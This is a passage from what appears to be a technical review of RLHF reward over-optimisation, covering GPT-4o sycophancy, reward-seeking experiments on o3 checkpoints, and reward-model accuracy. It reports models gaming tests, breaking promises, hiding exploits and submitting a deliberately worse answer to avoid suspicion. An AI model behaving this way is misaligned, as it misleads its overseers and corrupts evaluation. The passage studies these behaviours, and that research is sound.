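OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025, gave more detail. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believed that the user ratings probably made the problem worse, because they sometimes favour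 agreeable answers.

OpenAI called this an early assessment. Neither account reports an experiment that removed one change at a time, so the contribution of the thumbs ratings is unknown. The accounts also differ slightly in emphasis, since the first describes thumbs ratings as a normal part of shaping the model's behaviour and the second as an additional reward in this update.

OpenAI's tests before the release had looked good, but none of the tests used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy. The company had also tried the update with a small number of users, who seemed to like it. That trial relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so it could easily miss a fault that users enjoy. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive results from users, and later called this the wrong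 decision.

Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let problems such as deception or unreliability block a launch even when user trials look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and, in some cases, to let volunteers try models early. In training, it planned to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction, which is still a judgement by users, but one they make after they have had time to find out whether the advice was good.

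OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the word "goblin" became 175% more frequent in ChatGPT's answers after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI traced the increase to a reward for a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. This personality produced 2.5% of answers but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited, the reward tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" above other answers to the same problem. Mentions also rose in answers without the Nerdy instructions. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training and had learned the habit.

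The account doesn't specify whether the Nerdy reward was based on human ratings, so this may not be a copied human mistake. But any rater who judges one answer at a time would have trouble noticing the fault, because one goblin can be charming and it takes reading many answers to see the problem.

### Raters with more time and better tools

How often raters are wrong depends on their working conditions. Better conditions can raise the quality ceiling by letting raters notice differences they used to miss. In the robot hand example, adding a few lines to the scene was enough to do this.

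Sharma and colleagues compared Claude 2's reward model with an idealised scorer that always prefers truthful answers. They instructed a model to be sycophantic, had it write 4,096 answers to each misconception, and used each scorer to pick the best. On the hardest misconceptions, the reward model picked a sycophantic answer about 75% of the time. The idealised scorer did so only about 25% of the time, presumably when none of the answers corrected the user, so perfect judgement would have prevented about two-thirds of the failures.

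Wen and colleagues' control experiment comes closer to testing real people under better conditions. In the reading task, several readers with no time limit judged whether answers were correct. Training on their judgments improved accuracy and misled the evaluators much less.

But giving raters more time isn't always enough. The task-specific reward model in the same study also learned from raters with no time limit, yet the policy trained on it misled evaluators badly. The reward model may not have learned what these careful raters noticed. Tools have limits too. The programming evaluators could run the code but still accepted nearly half of the trained policy's wrong programs.

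AI systems can help raters by criticising answers, generating test cases or debating each other in front of them. Wen and colleagues noted in 2024 that most studies of such methods hadn't tested them on subtle, misleading errors, the kind that matter here.

AI judges can also favour agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on an AI judge's verdicts, using rubrics that either emphasised or played down values such as supportiveness and empathy. The rate of inappropriate agreement was 2.95 percentage points higher when the rubrics emphasised these values than when they played them down. The researchers had picked these values because they were likely to make the judge favour sycophancy. Rubrics based on randomly chosen values raised the rate in some cases and lowered it in others.

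## When the policy reasons about what its grader rewards

PPO finds blind spots by chance, because it can only reinforce answers that the policy happens to produce. A policy that can reason about its grader (the reward model, test program or language-model judge that scores its answers) may be able to work out which answers will score well. Gao and colleagues thought their 2022 overoptimization curves might not hold for models that can deliberately manipulate the proxy reward model.

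Deliberate exploitation doesn't need the slow build-up that chance discovery does. If a policy has learned to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward, a hint about the grader can immediately lead it to routinely use an exploit that it would otherwise produce one time in a billion. This takes no further training, so the KL divergence measured during training gives no warning.

### Reward hacking without reward-seeking, and the reverse

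Reward hacking is behaviour that exploits an error in the reward, while reward-seeking is behaviour that depends on what the model believes its grader rewards. Neither implies the other, as Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a joint study by OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. In their example of hacking without reward-seeking, a model always skips difficult tests by adding `pytest.mark.skip` to them. It could do this out of habit, without representing the grader.

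Changing what such a model believes about the grader would separate the habit from reward-seeking:

| | Believes skipped tests count as passed | Believes skipped tests count as failed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Habitual hacker | Skips hard tests | Skips hard tests |
| Reward-seeker | Skips hard tests | Fixes the code |
| Model that does what its developers intend | Fixes the code | Fixes the code |

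If skipped tests do count as failed, the reward-seeker fixes the code and behaves just like the model in the last row, so training can't penalise it. Training against bad behaviour may also teach a reward-seeker only that graders penalise that behaviour.

A model's written reasoning can reveal that it is considering its grader, but not reliably. In one test, a late training checkpoint of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 was asked for a random odd number, and the prompt included a stray block of metadata describing a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should please the grader and answered 4. Other models show signs of tracking the grader without writing about it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about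 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading.

### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues therefore changed models' beliefs about the grader and measured how their behaviour changed. They continued training each model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, style guides and meeting transcripts, written as if some claim about the grader were true. The documents described what the grader rewards but never showed an AI system acting on that information, so the model had no behaviour to imitate. Stating what the grader rewards in the prompt doesn't work well, because a capable model may disbelieve the statement or recognise a test.

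Teaching a single belief gave ambiguous results. A model that learns that the grader likes a certain coding style may assume that users like it too, and adopt it to please them. So the researchers set the grader against another party. One copy of the model learned that the grader prefers style f and users prefer the opposite, and a second copy learned the reverse. The grader gap is

gap = logit(rate of f when the grader prefers f) − logit(rate of f when users prefer f)

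where logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p)). A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. Using the logit keeps the comparison fair when a style is already very common. A rise from 98% to 99.5% looks tiny, but it multiplies the odds by about four, just as a rise from 50% to 80% does.

The styles were deliberately unimportant: whether Python code builds a list with a compact expression or a loop, whether it uses single or double quotation marks, and whether it handles errors gracefully or stops at once. The grader was set against users, OpenAI's leadership, which stood in for the developer, and a fictional EU law, a control that the model had little reason to care about.

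To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the gaps correctly identified the party each version was trained to please every time. But on three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader over users. The researchers attribute this to weak training, since the original model already leaned towards the grader. This is plausible, but it makes the size of a single gap less trustworthy than a change in the gap between two versions of the same model.

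### How the grader gap grew during o3's training

The main experiment used four checkpoints, from early to late in one reinforcement-learning run for o3. The run focused on capabilities and included no safety training, so the checkpoints differ from the o3 that OpenAI released. The researchers trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three styles, six pairs of parties and two directions of belief. They tested every copy on 14 sets of coding tasks.

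On average, the gap in the grader's favour grew during training against all three rivals: users, leadership and EU law. The gaps among those three stayed flat or changed comparatively little. They serve as a control, since they should also have widened if later checkpoints had simply absorbed the documents better. The growth in the grader's favour was clear on short Python tasks and on a set called Broken Promises, but smaller and sometimes uncertain on longer programming exercises and on coding tasks that included a moral dilemma.

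Preferring one kind of quotation mark does no harm, so the researchers repeated the experiment with honesty. In Broken Promises, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but it can't complete the task without the tool. One copy learned that the grader rewards completing tasks at any cost while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other learned the reverse. They broke the promise this often:

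| | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Ratio of the odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early checkpoint | 40% | 24% | 2 |
| Late checkpoint | 87% | 9% | 68 |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it learned anything from the documents, so its dishonesty didn't come from a belief that the grader wanted completion. Believing that the grader wanted honesty changed its behaviour. A developer who saw only the 9% could easily conclude that the model valued keeping promises. The late checkpoint also had the larger gap on a second test, in which the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies reports to a regulator.

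Training on reward hacking seems to increase reward-seeking. Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had trained two models on coding tasks where they learned to rewrite the test files. On the list-building style, the average difference in the grader's favour rose from 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the hacking version. For Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 points to 15. The invented documents never mentioned rewriting tests, so the models had apparently learned something broader than that one behaviour.

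All the evidence of growth during an ordinary training run comes from o3. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, failed to replicate the result on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on automatically checkable tasks. Olmo's training may not have produced reward-seeking, or the documents may not have changed its beliefs in a way that affected its behaviour. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe many times, and they warn that a null result on a new model would be hard to interpret. The failed replication is a reason not to assume that all reinforcement learning has this effect, but it doesn't cast much doubt on the o3 result.

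### Sensitivity to a grader is not a fixed goal

A model may satisfy its grader because it values approval for its own sake, or because approval serves another aim, such as keeping further training from changing its current goals. Højmark and colleagues' measure cannot be used to distinguish these motives. It also applies only to the tasks tested, and a model that thinks about graders when writing code may not do so in ordinary conversation.

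Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several related motivations are at least about as plausible as a desire for reward on the current task, and carry different risks. Another possibility is that a model trained mainly on tests simply treats the grader's criteria as the best description of the task, and so follows them over other people's wishes. Such a model would show a large grader gap without having any goal that persists once grading stops.

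Most of these experiments also concern a different kind of grader from the reward models used in RLHF. In the documents for o3, the grader checks code automatically. Code graders often leave visible clues, such as unit tests, whereas a policy would have to infer from training that a particular reward model overrates apologies. The closest evidence comes from an earlier study that Højmark and colleagues cite, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025). It used invented documents to teach a model what reward models rate highly, and the model then behaved accordingly. So a policy can act on beliefs about what a reward model rates highly, but the study doesn't establish that PPO would lead a policy to form accurate beliefs.

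### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

A habit such as skipping tests works on one kind of task, while asking what the grader wants can help on almost all of them. Suppose that training samples 100,000 answers. A shortcut specific to one kind of task appears in 1% of the answers to it, and reasoning about the grader appears in 0.1% of answers to every kind. These invented figures give the following numbers of answers to reinforce, before training changes the rates:

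| | Each shortcut | Reasoning about the grader |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 kind of task | 1,000 | 100 |
| 100 kinds of task, each with its own shortcut | 10 | 100 |

The shortcut has a tenfold advantage when there is only one kind of task, but reasoning about the grader is favored when there are 100 kinds, provided that reinforcing that reasoning on one task makes it more likely on the others.

The toy model in *Physics of RL* also leads to the hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a framework for testing such arguments with measurements, called Trait Selection Decomposition. The researchers checked it on different reinforcement-learning pipelines.

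Developers often broaden training so that a model can't rely on a trick that works only in a few places. That should weaken narrow hacks, but if the hypothesis is right, it could also strengthen the general habit of working out what the grader rewards. The o3 experiment doesn't test this, because it followed a single run and didn't compare more and less varied training.

### Making learned exploits readable

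Training stores what a policy has learned in billions of numbers, which makes an exploit hard to find and remove. Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, instead improved the score by rewriting the model's instructions, leaving its parameters alone. Their method, GEPA, works in rounds:

1. A model, here Qwen3-30B-A3B, attempts a batch of tasks under the current instructions.
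2. A stronger model reads the instructions, the answers and their rewards, and proposes new instructions.
3. If the new instructions raise the average reward on the same batch, GEPA tests them on separate tasks and adds them to a pool, from which it picks the instructions to revise next.

Biddulph and Carroll tried this on three tasks with exploitable rewards:

| | What the model should do | What also earns reward |
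| --- | --- | --- |
| Hinted MMLU | Answer multiple-choice questions correctly | Giving the wrong answer that a hint suggests, on half of the questions |
| Targeted Sycophancy | Respond sensibly to a user's delusional idea | Agreeing, if the user's past conversations show trust in AI |
| Word Chain | Link two words through common phrases and list possible flaws | Leaving out the flaws, so that the judge doesn't notice them |

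Word Chain comes closest to a blind spot in a learned scorer, because its exploit works by influencing a language model's judgement. The other two rewards are wrong by design.

For comparison, the researchers trained the same Qwen model with reinforcement learning. Among models that hacked often, a language-model judge found the exploit spelled out more consistently in GEPA's instructions than in the written reasoning of the reinforcement-learning models. Two human annotators agreed with the automatic judges on 88% of labels and with each other on 93%.

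The researchers then had a language model delete the instructions that described the exploit. Hacking fell and true reward rose, while the proxy reward fell, as it should when a model stops earning undeserved points. This method could be useful in RLHF, where developers can't simply correct the human preferences behind a flawed reward.

The comparison favours prompts in one respect, because the researchers chose exploits simple enough to carry out without written reasoning. In most GEPA runs, they also asked the stronger model to look for exploits, although the advantage seemed to hold without that request. In the main clean-up experiment, the model that edited the instructions started with information about which exploit to remove.

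GEPA may find different exploits from those PPO would find against the same reward. One variant reduces this difference by showing answers from a policy trained with reinforcement learning to the stronger model. Even without those answers, GEPA can be a practical way to check a reward before training, since reinforcement learning needed roughly 20 to 160 times as many calls to the Qwen model to converge.

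### How often current models cheat

In June 2026, METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. According to Højmark and colleagues, METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one case, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to extract information about secret tests.

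*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a December report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's latest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Less cheating is progress on reward hacking, but it is weak evidence that the models aren't reward-seeking, because a reward-seeker that expects a penalty for cheating will also stop, at least where it expects to be caught.

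The policy may also hide its reward hacking. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview in which the model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

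## Whether a more accurate reward model gives a better policy

Several experiments since 2024 have found that a more accurate reward model often doesn't lead to a better policy. If a policy can improve only along differences that its reward model detects, detecting more of them should help. Developers usually measure this by ranking accuracy, the share of answer pairs in a fixed test set in which the reward model scores the better answer higher. Guessing gets 50%. Some tests compare one good answer with several bad ones and count a success only if the good answer outscores them all, so with three bad answers guessing gets 25%.

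### What ranking accuracy leaves out

PPO leads the policy to write unfamiliar answers that a fixed test set doesn't include, and the reward model may be much less reliable on them.

Accuracy also counts every pair equally, no matter how much the two answers' true rewards differ. Suppose a reward model misorders 20% of pairs, but only pairs whose true rewards differ by less than 0.01. The answer it scores highest is then at most 0.01 worse than the best one, so the model does almost no harm even though it is only 80% accurate. The reward model in the earlier example ranked 99.6% of pairs correctly, but it overrated a harmful answer in an odd style and so led to the worst possible policy under strong optimisation.

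Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, too, whereas PPO's updates depend on their size.

Shang and colleagues trained four small language models against 13 public reward models, using the algorithm RLOO, and measured the results with a gold reward model. The table gives the change in gold score for four of the 13:

| Reward model | Accuracy | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B | OLMo-2-1B | Qwen3-1.7B |
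| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OffsetBias-8B | 86.4% | +0.38 | +0.28 | +0.24 | +2.19 |
| GRM-3B | 85.0% | +0.46 | +0.37 | +0.22 | +2.26 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 82.8% | −1.95 | +0.22 | +0.28 | −0.97 |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 77.8% | +0.40 | +0.33 | +0.28 | +2.01 |

InternLM2 ranked sixth of the 13 for accuracy. It gave OLMo-2-1B the largest gain of all, but it left Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B much worse than before training. When a GPT model compared the trained Llama-3.2-1B with the original, it chose the trained one only 0.9% of the time, so the decline wasn't an artefact of the gold reward model. A single accuracy figure for a reward model can't predict that it will improve one policy and harm another.

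### Moderate accuracy and saturation

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, reported that moderately accurate reward models gave the best policies for relevance, factuality and completeness. They used PPO to train three sizes of T5, an older family of small language models, to answer ambiguous factual questions. Separate reward models scored each quality, and training them for different numbers of steps gave accuracies of 49% to 69% for relevance, 64% to 77% for factuality and 44% to 70% for completeness.

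Chen and colleagues suggest that highly accurate reward models lead to overfitting, but a simpler possible explanation is noise. The reward models used to score the finished policies had accuracies of 69.6%, 77.8% and 70.9%, hardly better than the best ones used in training. With such unreliable scores, the best result among many runs could easily fall at an intermediate accuracy by chance. The study also covers only one dataset and one type of reward model, so it is weak evidence that extra accuracy makes the policy worse.

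The evidence for a plateau is stronger. Lu and colleagues built ten policies and ten reward models of varying quality from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and ran PPO on every pairing. GPT-4 then graded the resulting policies' answers to 1,000 questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. More accurate reward models produced better policies up to a point, but further accuracy didn't improve them.

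Lu and colleagues removed the prompts on which their best reward model disagreed with people about the policies' answers, then repeated the training. The policy improved, so the plateau probably came in part from errors that the accuracy test didn't cover.

*RewardBench 2* (2025), which introduced the benchmark of that name, reports a similar plateau. The starting policy, an 8-billion-parameter model called Tulu 3, averaged 54.1 on a set of tasks, and DPO raised this to 60.3. PPO roughly matched DPO with every reward model that scored between 49.8 and 68.5 on the benchmark. Below that range, benchmark scores roughly predicted how well PPO would work. Results dropped significantly when the reward model and the policy came from different base models, or when the reward model was trained on different prompts than PPO used.

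A better reward model can still improve the policy. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that a policy trained with one of its reward models beat policies trained with a baseline reward model on instruction-following tests. But the reward models may differ in more than accuracy, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of accuracy.

### Reward variance

Near-ties between scores slow training even when the ranking is perfect. Razin and colleagues measure them by reward variance, which for a prompt x is

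variance = average, over answers y drawn from the policy, of ( r(x, y) − average score )²

This equals half the average squared gap between the scores of two answers drawn independently. An invented prompt shows how little this has to do with accuracy:

| | Share of the policy's answers | True reward | First reward model | Second reward model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer A | 50% | 1 | 0.51 | 1 |
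| Answer B | 50% | 0 | 0.50 | −1 |
| Answer C | almost 0% | −1 | −1 | 0 |

The first reward model orders all three pairs correctly, while the second misorders B and C. But the reward variance is 0.000025 under the first and 1 under the second. For a simple policy in which the answers share no features, training with the second reward model initially separates A from B 200 times as fast. The first model gives A and B similar scores, and most of the spread in its scores is between those two and C, which the policy hardly ever gives.

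Razin and colleagues proved that, for any starting policy, true reward can take arbitrarily long to rise by a given amount under a perfectly accurate reward model. Under another reward model that is almost completely inaccurate, the same rise takes at most a time proportional to 1/p, where p is the starting probability of a sufficiently good answer. It scores that answer far above the rest, which it can rank in reverse order. With a million possible answers, it would then rank at most 0.0002% of pairs correctly.

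The proof assumes exact gradients and a policy with a separate parameter for each answer. At almost any level of accuracy, the policy improves quickly with some reward models and slowly with others, so the proof doesn't imply that accurate reward models are generally bad for training.

The starting policy also matters. Suppose two reward models each give a high score to a different good answer and the same low score to everything else. Training with either model can be fast if the starting policy sometimes gives the answer that model scores highly, but arbitrarily slow if the policy almost never does.

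To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, an open language model, with RLOO. Their reward models learned from pairs of answers that the policy had written, from pairs in the public dataset UltraFeedback, or from a mixture. A gold reward model labelled all the pairs. For comparison, the researchers also squeezed the gold scores closer together without changing their order:

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
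| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on an even mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on the dataset's answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Squeezed gold scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed gold scores improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. During the first couple of passes over the prompts, a learned reward model worked better than even the original gold scores, which had a variance of 0.256. With longer training, policies trained on learned reward models stopped improving sooner and could get worse.

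After one pass, the gain in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.51 with accuracy on the dataset's answers, and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These correlations come from only a handful of reward models, including one designed to be accurate and slow, so the negative ones are little evidence that accuracy reduces the gain.

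The choice of test set matters more. The reward model trained only on the dataset was the most accurate of the learned reward models on the dataset's answers, but the least accurate on the policy's own answers. Reward models with this combination trained policies poorly and tended to cause reward hacking.

High variance isn't enough either. In a second experiment, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance of four public reward models for every starting policy. Training with it produced the largest rise in the reward model's own score, but not in gold reward, because the model was inaccurate. For best-of-n, variance doesn't matter, and a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

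### Judges that reason before they decide

A generative reward model, or judge, is a language model that reads two answers and writes a verdict, often after some reasoning. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compares two kinds of judge for creative writing. One kind was trained by supervised fine-tuning to give only a verdict, and the other with GRPO to reason first. The judges had between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters, and a 32-billion-parameter gold judge labelled their training data. At every size, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often on held-out pairs of human-written stories.

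The researchers then trained policies with online DPO instead of PPO. In online DPO, the current policy writes two new stories for each prompt and the judge picks one, so the policy can find the judge's errors during training, as it can with PPO.

Each policy's Elo rating was based on the gold judge's choices, on a scale where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. In seven of eight matched settings, the verdict-only judge produced the policy with the higher peak rating. Its lead averaged 126 points across all eight settings, enough to win about two comparisons in three.

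One run, which trained a 4-billion-parameter policy against a reasoning judge of the same size, clearly shows over-optimisation. Between steps 320 and 460, the policy's rating by that judge rose from 1808 to 1972, while its gold rating fell from 803 to 502. That fall means the gold judge would prefer the policy's stories from step 320 to those from step 460 about 85% of the time.

Further training can make a judge more accurate but less useful for training a policy. One reasoning judge produced a better policy when it was 79.2% accurate than it did after more training, when it was 82.3% accurate. But larger judges generally produced better policies, even when the judge was already larger than the policy, so these results do not support using weak judges.

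The cause is unclear because the judges differed in training method as well as in whether they reasoned. Their errors may also have affected training by different amounts, since reversing a label changes the DPO update more for some pairs than for others. Two judges with the same error rate can therefore lead to different policies.

The ranking also depends on the gold judge, which was itself a verdict-only Qwen3 model and so may have shared preferences with the judges that did best. When another Qwen3 model, with 235 billion parameters, compared the best policies from two settings, those trained by verdict-only judges won only 42 of 80 comparisons. In one of these settings, 94% of the stories from the verdict-only judge's best policy had the same opening line, which human readers would probably object to if they saw several of the stories.

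Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, found a sharper contrast between two judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose accuracy differed by at most 0.6 percentage points on three benchmarks. Each judge then supervised the training of the same 8-billion-parameter policy. The reward rose steadily under both, but the policy's results on other tests improved with Qwen3-14B and collapsed with RRM-32B.

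The judges' written reasons suggest an explanation. In one example, a user is upset about a presentation that went badly, and a judge rightly prefers a comforting answer to a clinical one, but only because the comforting answer contains a bulleted list. Lai and colleagues call this spurious correctness and measure it as the share of correct verdicts whose reasoning doesn't match a reference explanation. On HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences, the share was 59.0% for RRM-32B and 40.0% for Qwen3-14B, and the other two benchmarks showed similar gaps. A policy trained on such verdicts could learn to write lists instead of comforting people.

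Training Qwen3-14B only to give correct verdicts raised its accuracy on HelpSteer3 from 74.1% to 75.5%, but also raised its spurious correctness to 46.9%. Comparing two judges can't show that bad reasoning caused the collapse. The measure of spurious correctness also relies heavily on one model, Gemini 3 Pro, which wrote the reference explanations and checked whether the judges' reasoning matched them.

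### Robots that open the wrong drawer

High overall accuracy can hide the errors that matter most. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CRITICHACK*, used PPO to train a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. A reward model called Robometer scored each attempt from camera images. For comparison, other runs used the simulator's own record of whether the robot had completed the task:

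| | Before training | Change with Robometer | Change with the simulator's record |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opened the right drawer | 17.2% | +10.2 points | +13.9 points |
| Failed and opened the wrong drawer | 14.1% | +10.9 points | +1.6 points |

A developer who watched only the success rate would have seen a healthy training run. Robometer's accuracy also looked good, since a random success outscored a random failure 85.0% of the time. But a success outscored a wrong-drawer attempt only 53.9% of the time. Wrong-drawer attempts made up about 17% of the failures before training. Most of the others achieved little and got low scores, with successes outscoring them about 91.4% of the time. The overall figure is the weighted average:

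0.17 × 53.9% + 0.83 × 91.4% ≈ 85.0%

The formula for the ideal policy explains why both outcomes became more common. Under a strong KL penalty, exp(r/λ) is close to 1 + r/λ, so training multiplies the share of any kind of outcome by about

1 + (average score of that kind − average score of all attempts) / λ

An outcome therefore becomes more common if it scores above average, even if it scores no higher than success. Robometer's average score was 0.61 for wrong-drawer attempts, 0.64 for successes and 0.32 for all attempts. Wrong-drawer attempts and successes both became more common, replacing low-scoring failures.

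Luo and colleagues turned this into a check to run before training. A developer labels the starting policy's attempts by outcome, scores them, and looks for any kind of failure that scores above the outcomes it could replace. The check predicted correctly in all nine studies where they applied it, and they made seven of these predictions before training. In a task where the robot had to stack one of two cubes, the check flagged one of three arrangements as risky. Training with Robometer raised wrong-cube stacks from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and eliminated them in the other two.

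The drawer result also held on a physical robot, where wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% of trials to 24.2% after training with Robometer. The check's main weakness is that it covers only failures somebody has thought to label. With a language model, for example, a developer would have to anticipate invented sources before the policy had learned to produce many of them.

### Harm-aware accuracy

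Shang and colleagues use their analysis of harmless errors to correct ranking accuracy. Their harm-aware accuracy ignores misrankings in which the worse answers all score below the policy's average. It counts an example as correct if

highest score among the worse answers < max( score of the better answer, policy's average score )

Suppose the policy's average score is 1.0, and the reward model gives the better answer 0.4 and the worse one 0.7. Ordinary accuracy counts this as an error, but harm-aware accuracy doesn't.

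Across the four policies and 13 reward models, harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gain in gold score better than ordinary accuracy did, but its rank correlation with the gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. For Llama-3.2-1B, RM-Gemma-2B scored 86.4% on the harm-aware measure and InternLM2 scored 85.0%. That order is correct, but the 1.4-point gap is too small to show that training with InternLM2 will ruin the policy.

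Giving more weight to answers that the policy was likely to produce didn't consistently help. Measuring accuracy on RewardBench 2 instead of the training prompts made the predictions much worse. Shang and colleagues suspect that rankings contain too little information about true reward for any measure based on them to be fully reliable.

The correlations may also be low because the resulting policies often differed little in quality. Every reward model except InternLM2 raised Llama-3.2-1B's gold score by 0.35 to 0.46, although their accuracies ranged from 77.8% to 86.4%. This looks like another plateau, and a rank correlation gives the small differences within it as much weight as InternLM2's collapse.

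### Predicting the gain from repeated ratings

Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, try to predict the gain itself. Their method, PACE, starts from a sample of answers that each have a proxy score and at least two human ratings. For a small KL divergence K, it approximates the gain in human-rated quality as

gain ≈ A·√K + B·K

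This has the same form as Gao and colleagues' best-of-n curve, with A in place of α and −B in place of β, but PACE estimates the coefficients before any optimisation.

Let Z be an answer's score, measured in standard deviations from the average, and J its human-rated quality minus the average quality. Multiplying each answer's probability by exp(sZ) and rescaling the results to add up to 1 raises average quality by about s·avg(JZ) + (s²/2)·avg(JZ²). The KL divergence is about s²/2, plus a correction if the scores are skewed. Expressing s in terms of K then gives

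A = √2 · avg(JZ)

B = avg(JZ²) − ⅔ · avg(JZ) · avg(Z³)

A measures how closely quality rises with the score. B adjusts for answers with extreme scores, and a negative B means the gain starts to level off.

Choi and colleagues estimated the coefficients from 30% of the items in each dataset. They then predicted how much average human-rated quality would rise on the remaining items if high-scoring ones received more weight. At K = 0.10, the results were as follows, with each row on its own rating scale:

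| | Average gain | Error with A and B | Error with A alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summaries, one human rater as proxy | 0.2147 | 0.0174 | 0.0310 |
| Summaries, GPT-4o as proxy | 0.0680 | 0.0118 | 0.0165 |
| Translations, one human rater as proxy | 0.8524 | 0.0846 | 0.1298 |
| Stories, one human rater as proxy | 0.3327 | 0.0148 | 0.0162 |

More flexible curve-fitting methods did about as well as PACE, so its advantage lies mainly in its simplicity.

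A divergence of 0.10 nats is tiny. Best-of-2 reaches about 0.19, and the lowest divergence among the three summarisation policies that Stiennon and colleagues trained with different penalties was 3.8. PACE therefore can't predict where stronger optimisation will start to do harm.

Actual training was also harder to predict than reweighting. In a test with DPO, where a separate reward model replaced human raters, the policy achieved only about half the gain that ideal reweighting would have produced at the same divergence. PACE's average error was 0.017 for an actual gain of 0.021, which made it only slightly more accurate than predicting no gain.

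### Whether the ceiling survives

To refute the ceiling, an experiment would have to show a policy learning from a reward model's scores a distinction that the reward model can't detect, even through a correlated feature. None of these experiments shows this. The robot study comes close to demonstrating the ceiling directly. Before training, the robot opened the right drawer 1.2 times for every failure with the wrong one. After training with Robometer, which barely distinguished the two outcomes, the ratio was 1.1. After training with the simulator's record, which does distinguish them, the ratio was 2.0.

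Razin and colleagues' theorem is about training speed. A perfectly accurate reward model with low variance gives the policy no errors to exploit, but the policy may improve too slowly for the reward model to be useful. Since real training runs are short, such a reward model can produce a worse policy than a less accurate one would. The plateaus and collapses are compatible with a ceiling that depends on how well the reward model scores the policy's own answers, which a fixed test set doesn't measure.

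The results undermine the practice of choosing the reward model with the highest benchmark accuracy. A very low score is still a warning, but a difference of a few points between decent reward models is a poor predictor of how good their policies will be. Accuracy on the starting policy's own answers is more relevant, although it can become outdated as training changes those answers. A short trial run with each candidate, judged by people or an independent model, is probably a better guide if it runs long enough for over-optimisation to appear.

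## What the remedies achieve and where they stop

Some remedies for over-optimisation limit how far the policy moves, others improve the reward model, and a more drastic one replaces the reward model with an automatic check. A remedy raises the ceiling only if the score then captures differences in quality that it used to miss. Otherwise, the remedy can only bring the policy closer to the existing ceiling or keep it from getting worse again.

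### KL penalties and early stopping

Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty in one set of PPO runs, using a policy and a reward model with 1.2 billion parameters each. At a given distance from the starting policy, the gold score was the same whatever the penalty. A stronger penalty made the policy settle closer to its starting point, which had the same effect on the gold score as stopping an unpenalised run at the same distance.

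The penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence, so it widened the gap between proxy and gold scores. This is plausibly because a penalised policy has to gain as much proxy score as it can per nat, whether or not its output improves. Gao and colleagues warn that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. They also found that PPO's built-in limits on each update seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty, but they couldn't explain why.

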